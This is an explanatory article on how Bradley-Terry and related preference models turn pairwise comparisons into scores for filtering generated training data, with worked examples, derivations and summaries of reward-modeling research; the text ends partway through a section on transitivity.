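# Filtering Generated Training Data with Bradley-Terry Preference Models

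## How pairwise comparisons become a filter for training data

A generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, can produce many outputs for the same request, and some are much better than others. Developers often want to train a model further on the better ones, so they need a filter, a procedure that scores outputs and keeps some of them for training. One common kind of filter starts from comparisons. People or other models look at two outputs at a time and say which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons named after a 1952 paper, then converts these judgments into one number per output. Each output considered for training is a candidate, its number is its score (also called "reward" or "log-utility" in the literature), and the candidates that pass the filter form the kept set.

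### Why raters compare instead of grading

The answer to a sum is right or wrong regardless of what a rater thinks, but most requests have no correct answer to check against. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models after pretraining, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o. No reference poem exists, so the only evidence about which is better is which one readers prefer.

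Pairwise comparisons remove the effect of a rater's overall strictness, because the same person judges both poems at the same moment. If readers instead grade each poem, say from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent", every reader has to decide what a 3 means. A strict rater and a lenient one will give different grades even if they agree completely about the order of the poems, and a single rater may get stricter over an afternoon. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on relative rankings and treat any grades they collect as extra metadata. Comparing answers is also much easier for people than writing good ones themselves.

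A pairwise comparison doesn't measure absolute quality. Lambert points out that the preferred answer may also be wrong, just less wrong than the other. A filter that learns only from comparisons can therefore pick the best of a bad batch without indicating that the batch is bad.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The model starts from the idea that each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and that the probability of a rater preferring $i$ to $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

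$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An item with three times the strength of its rival wins three comparisons in four. Strengths are awkward to work with because they must stay positive, so most people write them as exponentials, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can be any real number. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives the second form of the same model:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

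The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$.

If four answers to one prompt, A, B, C and D, have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, each neighboring pair is one point apart, and raters prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. The probability rises to 0.881 for a two-point gap (A against C, or B against D) and to 0.953 for the three-point gap between A and D. So even at the widest gap, raters prefer the lower-scoring answer in about one comparison in 21, which is ordinary noise under the model.

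The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Scores of 102, 101, 100 and 99 would produce exactly the same probabilities because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, which is the formal version of the point about bad batches. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reproduces an early passage in which Bradley and Terry wrote that the logarithms of the strengths fall on a linear scale, and that any statement about differences between items should rest on them.

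The formula also assumes that the odds for some pairs determine the odds for others. A gap of one point means odds of $e$ to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, and odds multiply along a chain. If the odds are 2.72 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, they must be 7.39 to 1 for A over C. Real raters may not follow this pattern. If they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can describe their preferences, which is why tests of transitivity exist.

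### Choosing among more than two

Many interfaces show more than two candidates and ask for one pick. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry to this case is Luce choice, after the psychologist Duncan Luce. Each of $K$ candidates wins with probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths:

$$P(k \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

The four answers have strengths 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 11.475. If a rater sees all four at once, A wins with probability 0.644, B with 0.237, C with 0.087 and D with 0.032.

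The extension requires that the odds between two candidates not depend on which other candidates are available. In the example, A's probability divided by B's is 0.644 / 0.237, or 2.72. Without C and D, the two probabilities become 0.731 and 0.269, and their ratio is still 2.72. Luce later described his axiom as a probabilistic formulation of independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle that the economist Kenneth Arrow had made famous.

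The condition can fail when some candidates are near-duplicates, which is common in generated data. Suppose the model produces a fifth answer that is a close paraphrase of A and also has score 2. Luce choice now gives A and the paraphrase 0.392 each and cuts B from 0.237 to 0.144. But a rater who preferred B to A would presumably also prefer B to the paraphrase, so B should keep its 0.237 while A and the paraphrase split A's old share. Near-duplicates can therefore distort scores inferred from four-way picks. Checking the condition directly is hard because ratios of small probabilities are noisy, and Luce concluded in 1959 that a reliable test would need very large samples.

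### Where the formula comes from

The logistic curve follows from a simple model of how raters choose. Suppose a rater forms an impression $r_i + \varepsilon_i$ of each candidate $i$, the true score plus noise, and picks the candidate with the highest impression. Suppose also that the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians mostly use for extremes such as the highest flood in a year. The probability that a standard Gumbel variable falls below $x$ is $e^{-e^{-x}}$.

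Candidate $i$ wins if its impression takes some value $x$ and every other impression falls below $x$. Summing over all possible $x$, and substituting $t = e^{-x}$, gives

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_0^\infty e^{r_i} \exp\Big(-t \sum_j e^{r_j}\Big)\, dt = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

With two candidates this is Bradley-Terry, and with more it is Luce choice. The derivation also shows that a score gap measures a difference in quality relative to how much raters waver or disagree. If raters became half as noisy, the same four answers would get scores of 4, 2, 0 and −2, and A would win the four-way choice with probability 0.865 instead of 0.644.

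A Bradley-Terry probability can describe either wavering by a single annotator or disagreement among annotators, depending on where the randomness is assumed to lie. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind applying the formula to human annotations. Every answer has a fixed true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's score and picks the higher total, with no further randomness. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, a probability of 0.731 is the share of annotators who prefer A to B, and each of them would give the same verdict every time. The last assumption looks inconsistent when there are more than two answers, because the sum of two independent logistic differences is not logistic. But if the biases are independent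 Gumbel variables with a common scale, their differences are not independent of one another, and each difference is logistic. The paper notes that keeping the scores fixed and placing the randomness in the comparison itself gives the same formula. The two interpretations have rather different implications for a filter, but the formula doesn't show which one applies.

The older version of the argument uses Gaussian noise. The Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), was interested in how people judge weights, shades of gray and specimens of handwriting. He observed that one person gives different verdicts about the same pair on different occasions, and concluded that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate. He did not claim to have discovered that the fluctuations are normal. He defined the psychological scale as the one on which they are, and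 left it to experiment whether a single scale could make this true for all the specimens at once. In the simplest case, with equal spread $s$ for every specimen and no correlation between the two impressions, the model is

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\sqrt{2}\, s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The logistic and Gaussian curves give similar probabilities when the gap between two scores is small. If the Gaussian curve is scaled to match Bradley-Terry's 0.731 at a gap of 1, it gives 0.891 and 0.968 at gaps of 2 and 3, where Bradley-Terry gives 0.881 and 0.953. The curves differ much more at large gaps. At a gap of 6, the logistic curve predicts an upset about once in 400 comparisons, and the matched Gaussian curve about once in 9,000. A careless click in favour of a terrible answer is therefore much stronger evidence under the Gaussian model and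 will shift the scores further. Sun and colleagues attribute the popularity of the logistic version to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. It is more convenient because Gaussian noise gives no simple formula for a choice among four candidates and does not keep the odds between two candidates fixed when others are added.

Thurstone's full law is more general than either curve. It lets each specimen have its own spread and lets the two impressions in a comparison correlate. He wrote that a judge in a generous mood may see more merit in both specimens, and that an unusually fine specimen can make the other look worse. Bradley-Terry models neither effect. Thurstone recommended the equal-spread case only for "rather coarse scaling", and thought it safe to pool judgments from a group if the group was "not split in some curious way". Both cautions apply to modern preference data,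 because Bradley-Terry assumes the same noise for ambiguous and clear answers and gives each answer a single score even when the public is divided over it.

The ratio formula is almost as old. Ernst Zermelo used it to rate players in chess tournaments in a paper published in *Mathematische Zeitschrift* in 1929, though some later authors cite it as 1928. Glickman, who uses the earlier date in *Introductory note to 1928*, calls the paper far ahead of its time and says the field then lay mostly dormant for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the formula in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) records, and it is now named after them. Luce's 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior* proposed the choice axiom. One consequence of the axiom, as an account by Decision Science News explains, is the rule that divides an option's strength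 by the sum of strengths. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve, with one point of score corresponding to about 174 Elo points.

### The procedure in five steps

The early work on the Bradley-Terry formula was unrelated to training data. To use the formula as a filter, a developer applies it partway through a longer procedure.

1. **Generate.** A model produces several candidates for each prompt. The sampling has to be random enough for them to differ.
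2. **Compare.** Raters see a prompt with two of its candidates and mark the better one. Four candidates make six possible pairs, and raters usually judge only some of them.
3. **Fit.** Software looks for the scores under which the recorded verdicts are most probable, which is fitting by maximum likelihood.
4. **Select.** A rule turns the scores into a kept set. The best-known rule, best-of-K, keeps the highest-scoring of K candidates for each prompt, so it would keep A and drop the rest.
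5. **Train.** The model learns to reproduce the kept set, with the same loss function as in ordinary training on examples. Developers may mix in reference data, meaning real data or samples from a fixed earlier model.

One pass through generating, filtering and retraining is a round, and the model that comes out can supply the candidates for the next.

The explicit form of the procedure uses a reward model, a network that learns from the comparisons and then predicts scores for candidates that no rater has seen. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The network is needed in practice because raters usually see any given answer in only one comparison, which gives very little information about where that answer belongs on a scale. After training on a limited number of judged pairs, the reward model can score as many new candidates as the developer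 can generate. Lambert, who calls the method rejection sampling, reports that successful implementations have generated 10 to 30 candidates per prompt, or more. He lists WebGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Llama 2 Chat among the systems that used it, and calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. A closely related method, best-of-N sampling, generates and scores candidates in the same way but shows the highest-scoring one to the user instead of using it for training.

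The implicit form of filtering needs no reward model, and often nobody involved thinks of it as a filter. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) give the example of JourneyDB, a dataset of images from the generator Midjourney, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. A user types a prompt, such as "butterfly going to the bathroom", and Midjourney returns four images. The user asks for a larger version of one, and only these enlarged images enter JourneyDB. The user compares, scores and selects with a single click, so anyone who later trains on the dataset trains on images that users chose.

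Ferbach and colleagues model the click as Luce choice with K = 4. If the four images had the scores of the running example, image A would enter the dataset 64.4 percent of the time and D 3.2 percent. The average score of the chosen images would be 1.49, compared with 0.5 for a random pick and 2 for best-of-K. Users who never see a score would therefore still filter the images quite strongly, though less strongly than always selecting the image with the highest reward-model score. It is less clear how well Luce choice describes actual Midjourney users, who may enlarge an image to inspect a flaw, or enlarge two of the four. The paper's experiments use toy distributions and CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, so the choice rule remains an assumption about these users.

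LAION-Aesthetics, another image dataset they discuss, sits between the two forms. It contains synthetic images selected by a reward model that had learned from human feedback on an earlier collection, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions. The filter was explicit for whoever assembled the dataset, but both the filter and the original raters' tastes are implicit for a developer who downloads it as ordinary training data.

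### Filtering, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization

Filtering uses the score less than other ways of training on preferences do. If the filter keeps answer A and discards B, C and D, training treats A like any other example, regardless of how narrowly or widely it won. The discarded answers contribute nothing to training, so their probability falls only because A's rises.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the score throughout training. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the update raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its score, so the model also learns from poor answers. The standard objective is the expected score minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its ideal solution is a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$.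 Ferbach and colleagues show that implicit filtering can produce the same distribution. If users pick by Luce choice from a very large number of candidates, and the model learns the picks perfectly without seeing any scores or rejected samples, one round multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, which is the RLHF solution with $\beta = 1$. A model that starts out producing A, B, C and D equally often would then produce them with probabilities 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032.

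Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For a pair in which raters chose A over B, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the score of an answer replaced by how far the model has raised that answer's probability above the reference. Both members of the pair matter here, and what the loss rewards is the margin between them. Lambert notes a consequence that often surprises people: under DPO the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer frequently both go down, the rejected one further. Training on a kept set pushes directly in the other direction for A, since raising the probability of the kept answers is all that its loss asks for.

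## Collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model

A reward-model filter can only be as good as the comparisons used to fit the model. This section covers fitting first because how it works explains much of the advice about which comparisons to collect.

### The loss and a single update

A reward model starts out with more or less arbitrary scores, and training corrects them one batch of verdicts at a time. If a rater preferred answer $w$ (the winner) to answer $l$ (the loser), the loss for the pair is

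$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

This is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Its derivatives with respect to the two scores are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w} = -\big(1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l} = 1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Gradient descent raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the outcome that the loser would be preferred.

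Take answers B and C, with scores of 1 and 0, and suppose a rater prefers B. The model gave this verdict a probability of 0.731, so the gradient has size 0.269. With a step size of 1 (real steps are far smaller), B rises to 1.269 and C falls to −0.269. The gap is now 1.538, and the model's probability that B beats C is 0.823. The same calculation for other verdicts gives:

| Verdict | Winner's score minus loser's | Probability of the verdict | Loss | Change in each score |
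|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| A over D | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| D over A | −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

A verdict for A over D barely changes the scores because the model already gave that outcome a high probability. The opposite verdict moves them 20 times as far. If the scores are right, raters prefer D about once in 21 comparisons, and that one verdict cancels the small changes from the other 20. But a careless click for the wrong response in an easy pair also takes 20 careful verdicts to undo.

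The cancelling happens only if raters judge the same pair many times. If the data contain a single judgment that B is better than C and nothing else about either answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards widens, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

### One comparison per answer

The classical Bradley-Terry model suits chess federations' data because there are many games per player. It also suits data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from competing language models. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the conference version of their 2024 paper, cites more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. The items in the arena are the models, so there are only 130 scores to estimate.

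In reward modeling, every answer is an item. Raters usually see each answer once, so $N$ answers come with $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, roughly as many as a sorting algorithm needs, and the best-known methods need $N \log^3 N$. For 20,000 answers, the lower figure is about 200,000 comparisons, but the developer has only 10,000. These pairs also share no answers, so no chain of comparisons connects one pair to another, and separately fitted scores could not rank answers from different pairs.

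Statisticians solved a version of this problem in the 1970s by predicting scores from features. Suppose the features are whether an answer includes a worked example and how many errors it contains. An example adds 2 points and each error subtracts 1. Answer A has an example and no errors (score 2), B has an example and one error (1), C has neither (0), and D has one error and no example (−1). This leaves only two weights to estimate, however many answers there are. A new answer with an example and three errors scores −1, even though nobody has compared it with another answer.

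Each verdict can now change the scores of answers the rater did not see. If a rater prefers C to B, although the model scored B higher, a step of size 0.1 moves the weights from 2 and −1 to 1.927 and −1.073. A's score drops to 1.927 and D's to −1.073, although the rater saw neither answer. A real reward model replaces the two features with an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and answer. Verdicts still affect the scores of unseen answers, so if raters have a habit such as favoring long answers, the reward model will apply it to those answers too.

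Sun and colleagues prove that fitting a network to embeddings in this way works in the limit. They assume that the true preference probabilities vary smoothly with the embedding and that training gets close to the lowest achievable loss. Then, as comparisons accumulate, the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones, and over most of the embedding space the score gaps do too. The guaranteed rate is very slow, however. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound on the error shrinks as

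$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of embedding dimensions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how regular and smooth the true function is. With $d = 1000$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the exponent is about −0.004, so a thousand times more data would lower the bound by less than 3 percent. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle. It doesn't explain why reward models do well with tens of thousands of comparisons, which presumably has to do with quality depending on far fewer than $d$ properties of an answer.

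### Fitting the order without the formula

Best-of-K uses only the order of the scores. If the four answers had scores of 50, 3, 2 and −400 instead of 2, 1, 0 and −1, it would still keep A. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for selection therefore needs only order consistency, meaning that it ranks any two answers by their true quality, even if the gaps between their scores are wrong. The gaps do matter for some other filters, such as a fixed cutoff or a random choice weighted by score.

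If only the order of the answers matters, an ordinary classifier might be enough. The developer breaks up the pairs, labels each answer "won" or "lost", and trains a model to predict the label from the answer alone. The score is the predicted log-odds of winning. This method discards information about which answers were compared, so the same answer is labeled "lost" if raters paired it with a better one and "won" if they paired it with a worse one. But it lets the developer use any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision trees.

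The paper gives a guarantee that a model which predicts the raters' verdicts well will also rank answers correctly, but it requires almost perfect labels. If raters get 5 percent of pairs wrong, even a perfect ranking disagrees with 5 percent of the verdicts. The guaranteed share of correct orderings is then at most about 11 percent, which is worse than guessing, so the case for classifiers depends on the experiments.

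The experiments comprise more than 12,000 runs, using answers from six language models to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing reward model supplied the "true" scores, and simulated annotators, not humans, compared the answers, making more errors when two scores were close. Each fitted reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to each new prompt, and the original reward model scored the picks.

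With 40,000 comparisons, Bradley-Terry did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance fell less as the error rate rose toward 38 percent. At a fixed, moderate noise level, they also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The paper treats error rates of 5 to 38 percent as realistic for human raters, so many real datasets would fall in the range where classifiers did better. But the simulated annotators erred only because two answers were close, while real annotators also share biases, which makes their labels harder to learn from. The experiments also used small models fitted to embeddings, whereas developers typically train an entire language model as the scorer.

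### Which pairs are worth judging

Sun and colleagues also found that comparisons between answers to different prompts, which developers rarely collect, produced better reward models than comparisons within a prompt. To find out why, they generated ten answers per prompt and paired either the two middle-ranked answers or the best and the worst. Reward models trained on the middle-ranked pairs often hardly helped with selection, and comparing across prompts fixed most of this problem. The advantage of comparing across prompts was smaller with best-worst pairs. Random pairs from one prompt were about as close in score as the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary data collection probably has the same problem.

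The cross-prompt result may not hold for human annotators, who may have no single scale for judging answers to different prompts. The simulated annotator scores every answer on one scale, so it can readily compare a poem about a goldfish with an explanation of a tax rule.

The same paper concludes on theoretical grounds that raters should compare answers fairly close in score. Converting a predicted probability $p$ into a score gap roughly divides any error by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.045 for a three-point gap. The same error in probability therefore produces an error in the score gap about five and a half times as large for the three-point pair as for the even one. This reasoning assumes a good estimate of the probability, but a single verdict on a near-tie is almost random.

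Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate how many verdicts it takes to estimate the probability that raters prefer one response in a pair to the other. When that probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, estimating it to within 0.1 takes 28 to 97 verdicts per pair, depending on the confidence required. Developers usually collect one, and the loss then gives a 51–49 preference the same weight as a unanimous one.

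Their remedy is to train a first reward model on all the pairs, rank the pairs by the absolute gap between the two responses' scores, and retrain on the pairs with the widest gaps. As a check, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the narrowest gaps, and 83 percent of the time in the fifth with the widest.

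Lin and colleagues then used the retrained reward models for reinforcement learning and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models' answers with the answers humans had chosen. For Llama-2-7B, the win rate rose from 80.1 percent with all the data to 89.8 percent with the 60 percent of pairs that had the widest gaps. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 64.3 to 75.0 percent with half the pairs. These are the best results among several cutoffs, so they somewhat overstate what a developer would get from a cutoff chosen in advance. Still, filtering by gap beat random subsets of equal size at nearly every cutoff. The retrained reward models were more confident but no more accurate on held-out human verdicts.

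When each pair gets one label, clear differences make better training data than near-ties, and near-ties are worth collecting mainly if several raters judge each one. But performance fell again when Lin and colleagues kept less than about half the data, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference. A filter that picks the best of 30 candidates also has to choose among several good answers at the top, and training only on obvious contrasts gives the reward model few examples of such close comparisons.

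### Pairwise verdicts or absolute ratings

Earlier comparisons of ratings with pairwise verdicts used different prompts and answers for each, so they could not separate the effect of the format from the effect of the data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both for the same answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated each of two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid.

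The pairwise question picked up differences that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases. Annotators agreed only moderately on the direction and strength of preference, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 (0 means chance agreement, 1 perfect agreement). The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts for each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. This raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

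Two kinds of reward model, both trained from Llama 3.1 70B, were tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The model that predicted helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the one trained with the standard Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5. Multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference, so that a "much better" verdict counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one, raised the Bradley-Terry score to 92.7. Requiring a wider score gap for stronger preferences instead gave 91.5, no better than the standard loss.

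The test has fewer than 3,000 items, so sampling error alone is about half a point, and 93.0 and 92.7 are effectively tied. Training the ratings model further on strength-weighted comparisons gave 93.7, and then adjusting the weights gave 94.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in the annotations.

Ratings models are easier to use as filters, though, because they score answers on the scale the annotators used, where 3 means mostly helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful. A developer can keep only the answers that score above 3, even if that leaves none for some prompts. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores, which ranged from −33.50 to 2.654 on RewardBench, have no such fixed meaning, so a developer can use them only to compare answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend ratings models for filtering training data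 and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to learn an absolute rating scale from pairwise comparisons. Its reward model outputs a probability for each possible rating, and training raises the probability that the winner's rating exceeds the loser's. Labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" anchor the ratings to actual quality. Not every answer needs a label, because the developer can mix labeled answers with ordinary preference pairs.

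### More data or cleaner data

Public preference datasets contain tens of millions of pairs, many labeled by language models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million such pairs and kept 26 million after cleaning. People checked a small part, and language models relabeled a larger part, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. Most pairs went through an automatic step, in which the team kept those whose labels agreed with the reward models trained so far and passed many of the others to language models to judge again.

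In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs produced no improvement over the model trained on the small starting set. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a cleaned 1.8 percent of the mixture, about 290,000 pairs, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Performance kept improving as the team added more cleaned data. Many of the pairs rejected during cleaning had their labels reversed, and swapping the winner and loser made them useful.

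Careful human checking produced most of the benefit. In tests on the first round of cleaning, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Giving them notes on what a good answer should contain increased the gain to 1.1 points, and also giving them tools such as search engines and code execution increased it to 3.2. So some of the apparent noise in human preferences comes from raters lacking the means to find out which answer is right.

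The final models use the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Liu and colleagues found that variants of an older 27-billion-parameter model, which others had trained with modified losses, did not beat the original on average. They also found that gains above about 80 on RewardBench often don't carry over to other benchmarks. The reward model from HelpSteer2-Preference is near the top of RewardBench but averages 71.6 across the seven benchmarks they use, against 85.8 for their 8-billion-parameter model. Small differences on RewardBench are therefore weak evidence that one loss function is better than another. The Skywork method keeps labels that agree with earlier reward models, which may also remove legitimate minority preferences, and benchmarks built on majority verdicts would not reveal this.

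### A score or a written verdict

A language model can also compare two answers to a prompt by writing a critique and then naming the better answer. Researchers call this kind of judge a generative reward model, whereas a scalar reward model outputs one number.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) compared a language model judge with a Bradley-Terry reward model, both built from Llama 3.1 8B. Without training, the judge agreed with the preference labels in a general instruction dataset 52 percent of the time when it had to answer immediately, and 68 percent when it could reason first. The Bradley-Terry model agreed with the labels 73 to 74 percent of the time. The judge matched this, at 73.9 percent, after the researchers sampled its critiques and used DPO to favor those that ended in the right verdict.

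The judge generalized much better than the Bradley-Terry model to unfamiliar material. After training on mathematics, code and logic problems, the Bradley-Terry model scored about 94 percent on held-out problems of the same kind, and the judge scored 90.2 percent. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the Bradley-Terry model fell below chance, while the judge scored 87.2 percent. However, the judge's results come from a majority vote over 32 written critiques, whereas a scalar model like Bradley-Terry needs about as much computation as generating one word.

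Other comparisons are less favorable to judges. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter judge to reproduce the annotators' written reasons. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, below both kinds of scalar model, and slightly higher (90.0) when trained only to name the winner. The source of the critiques may explain the difference, because Mahan and colleagues also got poor results when they trained their judge entirely on critiques by GPT-4. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists DeepSeek's figures for two 27-billion-parameter models, which nearly tied on average, with 69.9 for the judge and 68.6 for Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry led 68.3 to 64.7 on real human preferences, and the judge led 69.0 to 57.9 on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness.

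Judges seem strongest where finding the better answer takes work. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest setting, and the best Skywork model scored 83.4. The Skywork model did better on knowledge questions but much worse on reasoning and coding. Reasoning models have improved much since those 2025 results, so judges have probably improved on such tasks too.

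Developers now mostly train judges by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for matching the human label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, point out that a judge with two options can be right by luck. They found that 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. They counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from a human's, so some may have given good reasons that the human left out. Rewarding judges for matching the main points of human critiques also made their verdicts more accurate. *AgentV-RL* (2026) instead trains a judge to check a solution over several turns using tools.

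A filter usually chooses among many candidates, which is awkward for a judge that compares two at a time. A scalar model scores 30 candidates in 30 evaluations, whereas judging every pair takes 435. A knockout tournament takes only 29, but its winner may depend on how the candidates are paired if the judge's preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

### What developers use for filtering now

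For tasks with checkable answers, recent projects often use no preference score. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) describes the common recipe, rejection sampling with a program in place of the reward model. The program keeps each response whose final answer matches the known correct one. The same program can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for agents in the physical world, uses such a program for both filtering and reward. The project first trains a model by reinforcement learning, then has it generate worked reasoning and keeps only examples whose final answer passes the program's check.

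Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a checker can reject every candidate for a prompt, and it gives a wrong answer no credit for being pleasant to read. If A, B, C and D were solutions to an equation, a checker might pass B and D and fail A, the raters' favorite. But it can't rank the answers that pass, so developers add rules for choosing among them. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about weather data, keeps at most two fully correct runs per question and prefers those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses.

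Pass-or-fail filtering discards a lot of useful training data when tasks are hard. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) describe the standard practice for training coding agents as dropping every run whose final code fails the tests. This improved their model's success rate on a set of real software problems by 2.4 percent. The success rate improved by 3.7 percent when they kept the failed runs, used a language model to find the wrong steps, and excluded only those steps from the training loss.

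Many requests still have no verifiable answer. *RubricHub* (2026) uses written rubrics to score responses to some of these. Several models answer each prompt, a program or a language model checks each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the share of points earned, from 0 to 1, is used to select training data. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score has a fixed zero and maximum, but it depends on the rubric listing the right criteria. Scalar models trained on preferences remain an option when nobody can write the criteria down. It is less clear how often the largest developers still use them as filters, because these recent papers mostly describe specialized systems, not the full training of a flagship chat model.

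The benefit of adding a quality score to basic checks is also uncertain. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports a direct test with Qwen 3.6 Turbo, which scored 11.41 on the paper's coding evaluation before training. A stronger model wrote entire code repositories, simple rules removed empty, malformed and timed-out attempts, and the stronger model graded the remaining 19,050 runs. Training on the roughly 9,000 runs graded 8 or higher gave a final score of 23.52, against 21.61 for a random selection of the same size. Training for longer on all 19,050 runs gave 24.75. The score for the full set also dropped from 23.14 to 21.15 between two checkpoints before recovering, and that drop was about as large as the filter's gain over random selection.

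## Testing whether preferences are transitive

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model produces scores even if the raters' preferences have no consistent order. Those scores can't show the inconsistency, because if A scores above B and B scores above C, A must score above C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this imposed transitivity a decisive disadvantage, since real feedback may contain cycles. To check for cycles, a developer has to examine the original comparisons.

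### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Raters waver and disagree, so definitions of transitivity have to use probabilities. Suppose raters prefer A to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that they also prefer A to C at least half the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires the probability that they prefer A to C to be at least as large as the smaller of the other two probabilities. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the larger one.

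Bradley-Terry requires more than any of these. Since odds multiply along a chain, log-odds must add:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)} = \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} + \ln\frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)}$$

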